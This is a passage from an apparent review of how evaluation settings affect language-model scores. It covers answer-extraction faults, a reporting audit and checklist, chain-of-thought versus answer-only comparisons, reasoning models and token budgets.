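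The second call could in principle solve the question afresh. To test how much the choice of model for this step mattered, Jo and colleagues had other models give the final answer. When Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, answered from Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the score was 86.3%, compared with 87.1% when Qwen3-32B answered from its own. Nearly all of the score therefore came from the reasoning. But a small DeepSeek model based on Llama scored 68.8% when it answered from its own reasoning and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B answered from that reasoning, so a stronger model can raise the score. Jo and colleagues sensibly recommend using the tested model for both steps.

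The scoring method also affects how much reasoning appears to help. Qwen3-32B scored 78.4% on MMLU with reasoning off, using option scoring. With reasoning on, it scored 82.1% under the best extraction rule and 87.1% with Answer Regeneration. Reasoning therefore appeared to add either 3.7 or 8.7 points, depending on how the harness found the answer.

Scorers built on language models also make errors, and some of these raise the tested model's score. Molfese and colleagues made 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion named another. A careful reader would mark these as having no valid answer, but the larger version of xFinder did so for only 1.9% of them. Given deliberately ambiguous replies, it picked an option in up to 58.9% of cases on MMLU-Redux, and 68.2% of those picks were correct, apparently because it was answering some of the questions itself.

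#### The last number in the reply

Cheng and colleagues found a scoring fault in two open evaluation frameworks, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct. On GSM8K, the software took the last number in the reply as the answer. Models prompted without examples often put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and may then write more. If a model boxes 12 and adds that this is Mina's change from £20, the scorer records 20. The prompt in Cheng and colleagues' experiments told models to box the answer.

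The fault lowered scores for zero-shot chain of thought in particular, because zero-shot prompts lack the solved examples that teach a model to finish in the format the scorer can read. With the faulty scorer, prompts with examples scored higher than prompts without them. After Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the number in the box, the zero-shot prompt scored highest.

The examples had helped models with the answer format more than with reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues blanked out the questions and worked steps but kept the phrase "So the answer is", the examples still helped under the old scorer. With the corrected scorer, examples no longer helped most of the recent models, though they still helped some older and weaker ones, such as LLaMA2-7B.

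Reading a few dozen of the replies marked wrong would reveal most of these faults, because a person can easily spot a right answer in an unexpected form or a reply that contains no answer.

### What published studies disclose

*Frontier Lag*, the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, measures how often papers report these settings. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research literature, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT". They then used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, such as one in medicine, law or coding, and gave a numerical result.

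The same DeepSeek model then recorded which models each paper tested and which settings the authors stated. The audit could also search the full text of 4,766 papers. Gringras and Salahshoor checked the more subjective labels against 231 papers that both had coded by hand. They used a language model to settle their disagreements.

| Papers that state | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|
| whether reasoning was on, in the abstract | 2.2% | 23 of 1,044 |
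| whether reasoning was on, in the full text | 21.2% | 111 of 524 |
| every setting that applied to the model, in the full text | 1.2% | 36 of 3,052 |

The first two rows count only papers that tested a model capable of reasoning. The full-text figure is the fairer measure because abstracts have little room for settings. About four in five of these papers don't state whether the model could reason during the test. However, the full-text group is not a random sample, since it covers only a quarter of the papers and over-represents medicine and education. Reporting is improving slowly. The share of papers that stated every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

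Some of the researchers behind the 413 full texts that omit the setting surely had reasoning on and didn't think to mention it, so the omission doesn't show that reasoning was off. The audit measures what readers can learn from the papers. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they cannot say how many results would change with reasoning on.

They did try to illustrate how much several weak choices together could lower a score. They started with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and applied nine downgrades to arrive at 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those also switches to an older model. The step labelled "reasoning", for instance, compares Opus 4.6 with Opus 4, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from the reasoning setting.

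Gringras and Salahshoor found no support for their hypothesis that papers concluding that AI fails at a task got that result by testing weaker models. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, to measure how far each paper's best model lay behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points. Papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away.

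The DeepSeek model's agreement with the human coding of positive and negative conclusions fell just short of the standard set in advance, so errors in its labels could have hidden a small difference. The comparison also concerns the choice of model, so it doesn't show whether researchers switched reasoning off more often in papers with negative conclusions.

### A checklist for reporting

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist named VERSIO-AI. It covers:

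- the exact model version, how the researchers accessed it, and when
- why they chose that model from its family, what their claim covers, and what they compared the model with
- whether reasoning was on and at what effort, the tools and scaffold, and the prompting strategy
- the sampling settings, the number of runs, and whether the conclusions match the evidence

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, makes a claim that doesn't fit the model tested, or, where it applies, omits whether reasoning was on. They estimate that meeting these requirements would add about two sentences to a typical paper. Medical researchers already have several reporting checklists for AI, including TRIPOD-LLM, which has 19 main items, but according to Gringras and Salahshoor, none covers the reasoning setting.

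The proposal is a draft. Its separate specification has a different rejection rule, based on the model version and test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two.

None of the checklist's 13 item titles mentions the output limit, the stop sequences, the order of the fields or the rule for extracting answers, although these cause some of the faults described above. A researcher could report the model version, the prompt and the reasoning setting in full, yet publish a GSM8K score without disclosing that the harness takes the last number in the reply as the answer.

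## How much does blocking reasoning lower scores, and on which tasks?

The simplest way to measure the effect of blocking reasoning is to give a model the same questions twice, once with permission to write out its steps and once without, changing nothing else. Researchers have published more than a thousand such comparisons. Scores drop most on problems that take several calculations in a row. On grade-school maths, three of the strongest models of 2022 scored between 31 and 43 points lower when they had to answer immediately. The drop is usually small on questions about everyday knowledge, and models do better without the steps on a few kinds of task.

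### The first comparisons

BIG-bench is a large public collection of tests for language models. In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of its tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater, and called them BIG-Bench Hard. They tested models on the tasks with answer-only prompts and with chain-of-thought prompts, and concluded that answer-only testing had underestimated the models.

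The choice of tasks favoured that conclusion. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) point out in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* that BIG-Bench Hard consists largely of problems that need algorithms, arithmetic or logic. Its Navigate task, for example, looks like a test of spatial reasoning but depends heavily on counting steps.

Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on two BIG-bench tasks, using the step-by-step phrase and no solved examples. One is a smaller version of the cups problem, in which the model has to say where three objects end up after people swap them. The model scored 31.3% when it answered at once, about what guessing would give, and 52.4% with written steps. On the other task, working out a date from a short description, its score rose from 49.3% to 67.5%.

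#### Size of the model

Wei and colleagues used solved examples in both conditions, with or without the working. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems, the effect depended heavily on the size of the model:

| Model | Answer only | Written steps | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
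| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

The small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Many of their replies were also repetitive or never reached an answer that the scorer could read, so part of the drop in their scores came from the scoring. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%, the smallest GPT-3 model fell from 20.6% to 0.9% when it wrote steps.

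Wei and colleagues originally reported that chain-of-thought reasoning helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, but it now helps some much smaller ones. In 2025, Molfese and colleagues tested small open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and these did slightly better on science and maths questions when the prompt asked for reasoning. Better training has evidently let much smaller models write useful steps.

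#### Number of steps in the problem

One of Wei and colleagues' comparisons comes close to isolating the effect of the number of steps a problem requires. It uses two parts of MAWPS, a collection of arithmetic word problems. SingleOp problems take one operation, and MultiArith problems take more than one. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on SingleOp with or without written steps. On MultiArith, it scored 42.2% when it answered at once and 94.7% with written steps.

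So with its steps written out, the model did as well on the longer problems as on the one-step ones. Someone who saw only the answer-only scores would have concluded that it could do single sums but was poor at combining them. (A model that already scores 94% has little room to improve, so SingleOp could have hidden a small benefit.)

Tasks that involve manipulating symbols showed some of the largest differences. In one, the model has to join the last letters of the words in a name, so "Lady Gaga" becomes "ya". LaMDA 137B scored 5.8% on two-word names when it answered immediately and 77.5% when it wrote out its steps first. In another, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after people have either flipped it or left it alone. Writing out the steps raised the same model's score from 49.0% to 99.6%.

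#### Both scores depend on the prompt

Kojima and colleagues obtained similar gains by adding one phrase to the prompt. Text-davinci-002's score rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, from 0.2% to 57.6% on joining the last letters of four words, and from 12.8% to 91.4% on coin-flip questions.

But as in Kojima and colleagues' StrategyQA test, the answer-only prompt had kept the model from giving usable answers. When they ended both prompts with "The answer is", the model scored 53.8% with the answer-only prompt and 87.8% with written steps, so the gain shrank to 34 points. More than half of the original difference therefore came from the wording. To estimate fairly how much the steps add, a tester needs a good prompt for the steps and the best answer-only prompt they can find.

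A prompt that asks for steps can also be poor. Three co-authors on Wei and colleagues' paper each wrote their own working for the same coin-flip examples, and LaMDA's score ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on whose working it saw. When they tried to get models to reverse a list of five items, two co-authors failed to write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. Without that third prompt, the paper might have listed this as a task on which chain of thought doesn't help.

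Later models such as ChatGPT solved the great majority of *cognitive reflection tests*, which are short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, even when their reasoning was blocked. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment that blocked reasoning by telling ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation. Writing out steps did help the models avoid the tempting answer.

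### Measuring the gain in training compute

A gain of 20 points on one test may be easier to achieve than a gain of 5 on another, so it is hard to compare such figures across tests. Davidson and colleagues convert them into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computation C, and written steps raise its score. Let C′ be the amount of training computation that an answer-only model would need to reach the same score. Then

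compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

The estimate for GSM8K uses the PaLM scores in the table above. PaLM 62B scored 29.9% with written steps, while PaLM 540B scored 17.9% without them. Google trained all the PaLM models on the same 780 billion tokens, so training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, and the 540B model took 540 ÷ 62 ≈ 9 times as much as the 62B model. It still scored well below the 62B model, so an answer-only PaLM model would need more than 9 times the compute to match the 62B model's score with written steps.

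On the task of joining the last letters of words, PaLM 8B with written steps beat PaLM 540B without them, so writing out the steps helped the smaller model more than a 67-fold increase in size would have. A tester who compared the two models on this task and blocked only the larger one's reasoning would wrongly rank the smaller one higher.

These figures don't apply to every model and test. Written steps slightly lowered PaLM 8B's score on GSM8K, so the gain there is below 1. Google also trained the largest PaLM model on no more text than the smaller ones, so that model got less out of its training compute than it could have. A better-trained model might have matched the 29.9% with less than 9 times the compute.

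Davidson and colleagues therefore made a second set of estimates with newer Anthropic models, which they expected to be better trained. They had answer-only scores for models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, and assumed that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of model size. From this, they calculated how large an answer-only model would have to be to match the 52-billion-parameter model when it wrote out its steps.

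To see how this works, suppose the answer-only score rises by 10 points between the two sizes, and written steps add 1.5 points to the smaller model. The steps are then worth 15% of the distance between the models on the logarithmic scale, and the gain is

(175 ÷ 52)^0.15 ≈ 1.2

Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.2 for MMLU and gains of 1.3 to 2 for six other datasets, including science questions and everyday reasoning. Their method failed for AQuA, a set of algebra problems, giving 0.05 because the larger model did worse than the smaller one when both answered immediately. Yet writing out steps raised the larger model's AQuA score by more than 10 points.

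Better training and less mathematical tests could each explain why these gains are so much smaller than 9, and the data can't separate the two. A single multiplier for the effect of chain of thought would be misleading, because blocking reasoning can make a model look as if it had been trained with a small fraction of its actual compute on one test and barely lower its score on another.

### Mostly mathematics and symbols

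Many readers of these early papers came to expect that writing out steps would help with nearly any question that takes thought. Sprague and colleagues tested this in two ways.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" compiles 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers, taken from 110 of 4,642 papers searched from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. Writing out the steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

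Then they ran their own experiments with 14 models on 20 datasets, and checked that the models answered early when told to. Reasoning before answering raised individual models' scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder maths problems. The gain was close to zero on tests of commonsense and reading comprehension, whether or not the prompt contained solved examples.

Sprague and colleagues call a problem *symbolic* if it has a natural, widely accepted formal system for solving it. Multiplying 12 by 4 is symbolic. A CommonsenseQA question about where on a river you could fill an upright cup on a sunny day is not, because nobody would naturally write it as equations. Some tests, such as the murder mysteries in the MuSR dataset, fall in between. The murderer is whoever had a motive, the means and an opportunity, but a model needs common sense to decide who had them.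 Writing out the steps helped moderately on these mysteries.

#### The equals sign

Sprague and colleagues split the questions in MMLU, which covers maths, law, history and many other subjects, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. The group with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from written steps.

This test is clever and easy to run, but it groups questions partly by how the model answers them. A question also goes in the equals-sign group if the model writes an equation while answering it. The sign is therefore good evidence of where the gain arises, but less reliable for predicting in advance which questions will benefit.

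Sprague and colleagues also checked how often the gains outside maths and symbolic reasoning could be luck. With 13 such datasets and 14 models, they had 182 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about nine of those would look significant by chance even if the steps did nothing. They therefore divided 5% by 182 and counted a gain only if its p-value was below 0.00027. Fifty-nine comparisons passed, and 26 of those were on MMLU or a harder version, MMLU Pro, where the maths questions accounted for most of the benefit. (So strict a threshold will miss some small but real gains.)

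Just under half of the other significant gains were on StrategyQA and MuSR, and the rest were spread across the remaining datasets. StrategyQA's questions require a model to find and combine several facts, and 10 of the 14 models improved on it. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues had found almost no difference on the same test: 54.3% with the better answer-only prompt and 54.8% with step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning steps may therefore help a new model on a task where they made no difference to an old one.

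#### Planning and carrying out

In another experiment, Sprague and colleagues split the work on maths and logic problems into making a plan and carrying it out. For a maths problem, the model wrote a short Python program as its plan. It then gave the answer immediately, worked through the program step by step, or had a Python interpreter run it.

On many of the datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain, and most of it came from working through the plan in writing. This fits the theory of serial computation, because carrying out a program means using one result to get the next. The interpreter did better still in most cases because it doesn't make arithmetic errors.

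Letting a model write out its steps on a maths test removes the largest single loss in score, but the model may still score well below what it could achieve if it can't also use a calculator or run its own code.

Sprague and colleagues also warn that the usual comparison is unfair, because writing out steps takes more computation than answering directly. They suggest giving the answer-only condition the same amount of computation, for instance by combining the answers to several different prompts. This is the right comparison for someone who has to pay for the model, but the extra computation is no reason to leave the steps out when testing what the model can do at all.

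Their conclusions concern prompted chain of thought in models up to 2024 and do not cover long-range planning. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length by default, and testers more often compare two settings of one model than two prompts. Extra reasoning still helps more on some tasks than on others.

### Tasks on which reasoning lowers the score

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models, and models that also process images, on six psychology tasks that people do worse on when they deliberate. Chain of thought significantly lowered the models' scores on three of them. So the human results are a useful but far from perfect guide to where chain of thought will hurt performance.

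*Mind Your Step (by Step)* lists implicit statistical learning, visual recognition, and sorting things by a pattern that has exceptions as cases where chain-of-thought reasoning hurts performance. In a typical test of implicit statistical learning, the participant sees strings produced by an artificial grammar and then judges whether new strings fit it, without being told the rules. The answer depends on picking up many small regularities at once, and there may be no short chain of reasoning that leads to it.

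Written steps had milder effects on the general-knowledge tests of 2022. On CommonsenseQA, they lowered GPT-3 175B from 79.5% to 73.5% and Codex, OpenAI's model for code, from 82.3% to 77.9%. PaLM 540B gained slightly, from 78.1% to 79.9%. Kojima and colleagues read some of the replies on this test and found that the reasoning was often sound, or wrong in ways a person's might be. Some replies reasoned well but didn't settle on one option, which suggests that the score understated the quality of the reasoning.

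Even in recent tests, longer reasoning lowers scores on some questions. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of questions meant to be easy for people and tricky for models, compared answers with and without extended thinking. Extended thinking helped on questions where the literal meaning is misleading and the model has to consider what someone intended, but it hurt on some trick questions about wording and some about simple physics. The paper attributes the lower scores to models sometimes abandoning a correct first answer, which is plausible but hard to confirm from scores alone.

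A similar pattern appears on tests of *theory of mind*, which ask what someone else knows or believes. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer deliberation was associated with wrong answers. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, so the length of the reasoning was probably part of the cause, not just a sign that models think longer about harder questions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls.

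#### When a higher score isn't the aim

For some tests, it isn't obvious which result is better. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the finding about implicit statistical learning. Tests of implicit bias look for associations between social groups and certain traits or roles, which are also patterns that a model absorbs from data without anyone stating them. Letting the models reason lowered the measured bias by up to 91% in some settings.

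A test of a product should use the product's own setting, but an answer-only test is better for finding out whether the bias exists at all, because written reasoning hides it.

#### Failures that written steps do not repair

Blocked reasoning also doesn't explain every low score. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. In one, the model had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the number after 8 is written as 10. In another, it had to judge the opening moves of a chess game in which the knights and bishops had swapped places.

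GPT-4 did substantially worse under the changed rules than under the usual ones, even though it could write out its steps. Wu and colleagues asked it simpler questions to check that it had understood the change, such as which number comes next in base 9. They found that the step-by-step phrase varied in how much it helped. These failures are better evidence of a real limit than answer-only failures would be, because they can't be explained by the model having been stopped from writing out its reasoning, which is one of the most obvious alternative explanations. However, they show only how models from 2023 did when asked in one way.

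### When asking a question is itself the obstacle

Testers can sometimes learn more about what a model knows by measuring the probabilities it assigns to words than by asking it questions. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares these two ways of finding out what a model has learned about English. For the unfinished sentence "The archer released the", a tester can ask the model whether "arrow" or "interview" is more likely to come next, or give it only the unfinished sentence and check which word it assigns the higher probability. As with the sentences about every child having studied, a model may have the knowledge and still fail to report it when asked.

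Hu and Levy tested six models, the largest from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, on four tasks. Two involved predicting or choosing the next word, and two involved telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For each task, they compared the direct method with three differently worded prompts. The direct method gave the best result in nearly every case. The few exceptions included the smallest model, which predicted the next word best when given an instruction.

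Models that did better than chance at judging single sentences scored higher when they saw the good and the bad sentence side by side. The less a prompt resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurements.

In Hu and Levy's direct method, the harness compares the probabilities of the words or sentences themselves, without giving the model a question. Option scoring also uses probabilities, but the model still has to express what it knows as an answer letter.

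Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. They contrast this with the linguist Roni Katzir's claim that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. Katzir wrote that people can correct a slip in grammar if they get more time, but that for language models "further time and resources are of no use". The direct measurements count against his claim, because they detect knowledge in models that answer the corresponding question wrongly. More time also clearly helps on maths problems, where models get it by writing out their steps.

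The experiments don't entirely rule out Katzir's position. Hu and Levy used no solved examples and only three types of prompt, and they acknowledge that models might have answered the questions better with examples. The direct method also can't replace written steps where those matter, because the right answer to a long calculation may have a low probability until the model has worked it out.

Outside testers often can't use the direct method, because it needs access to the model's probabilities. For example, OpenAI removed the option to get the probability of any chosen token from one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

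### Testing both ways

The table lists the main comparisons. They come from different models and years, so they show the rough size of each effect but don't predict any particular model's score today.

| Task type | Effect of allowing written steps | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with several steps | Large gain | 31 to 43 points on GSM8K for GPT-3 175B, PaLM 540B and Codex (Wei and colleagues) |
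| One-step arithmetic | None, or a slight loss | 0 to −2 points for the same three models |
| Manipulating symbols | Large gain | 51 and 72 points for LaMDA 137B; 14 on average in the papers that Sprague and colleagues reviewed |
| Logic | Moderate gain | 7 points on average in those papers |
| Exam questions without an equals sign | Almost none | As little as 5% of the total gain on MMLU |
| Everyday knowledge | Small, in either direction | −6 to +2 points on CommonsenseQA for GPT-3 175B, PaLM 540B and Codex |
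| Hidden statistical patterns, visual recognition, patterns with exceptions | Loss | Significant on three of the six tasks that Liu and colleagues chose |
| Grammar and plausibility | Not compared; reading off probabilities usually beats asking | Best method in nearly every case (Hu and Levy) |

A tester who knows the type of task can guess whether a model will score higher with or without chain-of-thought reasoning, but the guess will sometimes be wrong, and checking takes little effort. So it makes sense to run the test both ways and use the higher score as the estimate of what the model can do.

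For each type of task, the tester should choose whether the model answers at once or writes steps first. GPT-3 175B needed written steps on GSM8K but did better without them on CommonsenseQA. Its average over the two tests was 47.6% when it always answered at once, 60.2% when it always wrote steps, and 63.2% when it used the better method for each test.

Choosing the better of two replies separately for each question inflates scores. If a harness gives credit whenever either reply is right, a model that guesses on four-option questions will score about 44% instead of 25%, because it gets two chances.

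Even the choice between two overall scores inflates the result a little, since the higher score is partly the luckier one. Suppose that both ways of asking are equally good, that the model's true accuracy is *p*, and that the test has *n* questions. The standard error of each score, a measure of how far it typically strays by chance, is

*s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If the two scores vary independently, the higher one will exceed the true accuracy by about 0.56*s* on average. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, *s* is 5 points and the excess is about 2.8 points. With 1,000 questions, the excess is about 0.9 points. The excess is usually smaller than this because both runs use the same questions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. When one method is far better than the other, as on GSM8K, the excess nearly disappears.

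To avoid the bias from choosing a method and reporting its score on the same questions, the tester can use half of the questions to choose the method and report the score on the other half. If there are too few questions to split, the tester can publish the scores from both methods and the number of questions, so that readers can judge how much of a small difference might be luck.

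## What changes with models that are trained to reason?

Developers train reasoning models to think before their visible reply, either by using reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers or by training them on another model's written reasoning. Since these models reason unprompted, adding "think step by step" to the prompt helps little. Testers can still hold them back, but now mostly through the effort setting, the token budget and what the harness keeps between turns.

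### The shrinking value of "think step by step"

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a report from the Wharton School, measured how much the phrase still helps. They gave eight models GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at PhD level. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of three conditions:

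- **Direct:** the prompt told the model to give only the answer, without any explanation or thinking.
- **Step by step:** the prompt added "Think step by step."
- **Default:** the prompt added no instruction and required no particular format.

Five of the models were not trained specifically to reason. Writing out steps raised the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%, compared with answering directly. GPT-4o mini had the smallest gain, 4.4%, which could be due to chance. Many models wrote a short chain of thought by default, so an instruction to answer directly stops them from reasoning as they otherwise would.

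The phrase had little effect on the three reasoning models' average scores, which rose by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for its o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replies took 20% to 80% longer.

The study does not show that blocking a reasoning model's reasoning is harmless, because o3-mini and o4-mini think under either prompt. It compared their reasoning with and without a reminder to reason. Measuring the effect of a block would require switching the thinking off or cutting it short. The direct prompt did stop the five ordinary models from working in steps, and most of them did worse on the same questions.

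Asking each question 25 times also showed that a model's average score can rise while its answers become less consistent. With written steps, the share of questions answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and rose by 10.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even rare slips lower this share substantially, because a model that is right 99% of the time on a question has only a 78% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row. Those slips may matter to someone who needs a dependable product, but they are weak evidence that the model can't answer the question.

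### Switching the thinking off

Some reasoning models do surprisingly well without most of their thinking. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. The model first tries approaches, backtracks and checks its work in a "thinking box", then writes out a solution and an answer.

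Ma and colleagues filled the space where the model normally reasons with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and let the model continue from there. They call this method *NoThinking*. On two collections of formal proofs, it did about as well as normal thinking while using less than a third of the tokens. On contest maths and coding, NoThinking did worse when the model had one attempt at each problem.

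The gap narrowed with more attempts. Ma and colleagues measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, and NoThinking caught up on every test at the largest *k* they tried. If a computer can check the answers, as it can with formal proofs, a user can get close to the pass@k score in practice. Otherwise, someone has to pick the right answer from the attempts.

NoThinking looked even better when both methods had the same small token budget. On AMC 2023, a maths competition, it scored 51.3% with 700 tokens, against 28.9% for normal thinking. When the model reached the limit, the harness forced it to answer immediately. A limit of 700 tokens probably cut off many chains of thought before they could help with the answer, so the comparison measures the effect of interrupting thinking as much as the effect of thinking in general. With about 3,500 tokens, normal thinking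 did better on a single attempt.

These results are good evidence that a model can sometimes skip the long exploratory part of its reply. They don't show that it can do without written steps, because NoThinking keeps the second part, where the model works through the problem. A tester who switches reasoning off and also demands a one-letter answer removes both parts.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. When both sides of a comparison could use the same total number of tokens over repeated attempts, the results depended on how hard the problems were. The table shows these results beside those of Ma and colleagues.

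| Models | Test | Thinking off or empty | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (Ma and colleagues) | AMC 2023, 700 tokens | 51.3% | 28.9% |
| The same | Formal proofs, no fixed budget | About equal | About equal |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek pair (Shojaee and colleagues) | MATH-500, equal tokens | About equal | About equal |
| The same | AIME 2024 and 2025, equal tokens | Lower | Higher |
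| The same | Easy puzzles | Equal or higher | Equal or lower |
| The same | Medium puzzles | Lower | Higher |
| The same | Hard puzzles | Near zero | Near zero |

On AIME, a math competition, thinking gave models a larger advantage on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. Human contestants did better in 2025, so harder questions probably don't explain the difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen more of the 2024 questions during training, which would have helped them answer without thinking.

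Other work also found that difficulty matters. *AdaptThink* (2025) found that thinking brought notable benefits only on challenging problems, and that leaving the thinking box empty could work better on simple ones. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises research in which thinking generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, formal logic and strategic games but did little for simple factual questions. Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern when they prompted ordinary models to write steps.

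A test can make turning off a model's thinking look harmless if its questions are easy, or so hard that the model fails either way. Problems in between, which the model solves only with thinking, show how much performance drops.

### Token budgets

A model set to high effort can still run out of tokens. This matters most in tests of *agents*, models that act in many steps with tools, because testers usually cap the tokens, turns or time for each attempt. Until recently these caps rarely affected the results much, because models tended to get stuck early and waste any extra tokens.

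That seems to have changed with models released around November 2025, at least for hacking tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, each ran some of their private tests with much larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average.

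Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add around 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, so testing hard tasks thoroughly soon becomes expensive.

A small token budget hurts most on long tasks. Work that takes a person longer tends to take an agent more tokens, so under a low cap the agent gets a full attempt at short tasks but runs out partway through long ones. For example, The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

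This can distort a common measure of progress, the *time horizon*. AISI's version is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Over the past year's models, the upward trend was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, since newer models made better use of the extra tokens. (The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI elsewhere gives 12 hours as the length of the longest task in this set.)

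Larger budgets helped much less on some other tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They kept reasoning effort high and raised the total budget above what published tests typically allow:

| Benchmark | Typical budget, at most | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
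|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On the two software benchmarks, typical budgets were already large, so the small gains don't mean that models could manage with far fewer tokens. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model giving medical advice has no similar way to check its answers.

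The gains in the table also reflect help that an ordinary user might not have. Each run allowed up to 999 submissions. For four of the five benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, and for HealthBench they used the best partial score. In half of the runs, the model also received the score for each answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. FrontierMath gains varied widely between models, and the test used only 12 problems.

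The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that using more tokens brings diminishing returns and eventually stops helping, in models from every period it examined. It estimates that running a model with about 25 times more computation gives the same benefit as training it with ten times more. The point where improvement stops depends on the model and the task. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was still improving on network attacks when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

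### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

If a small budget can cause a failure, critics can blame the budget for almost any failure. Critics did this in June 2025, after Shojaee and colleagues published their paper on reasoning models and puzzles.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to move the stack to the third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes

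2ⁿ − 1

moves, so three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. This gives testers an easy way to make the task longer without changing its rules.

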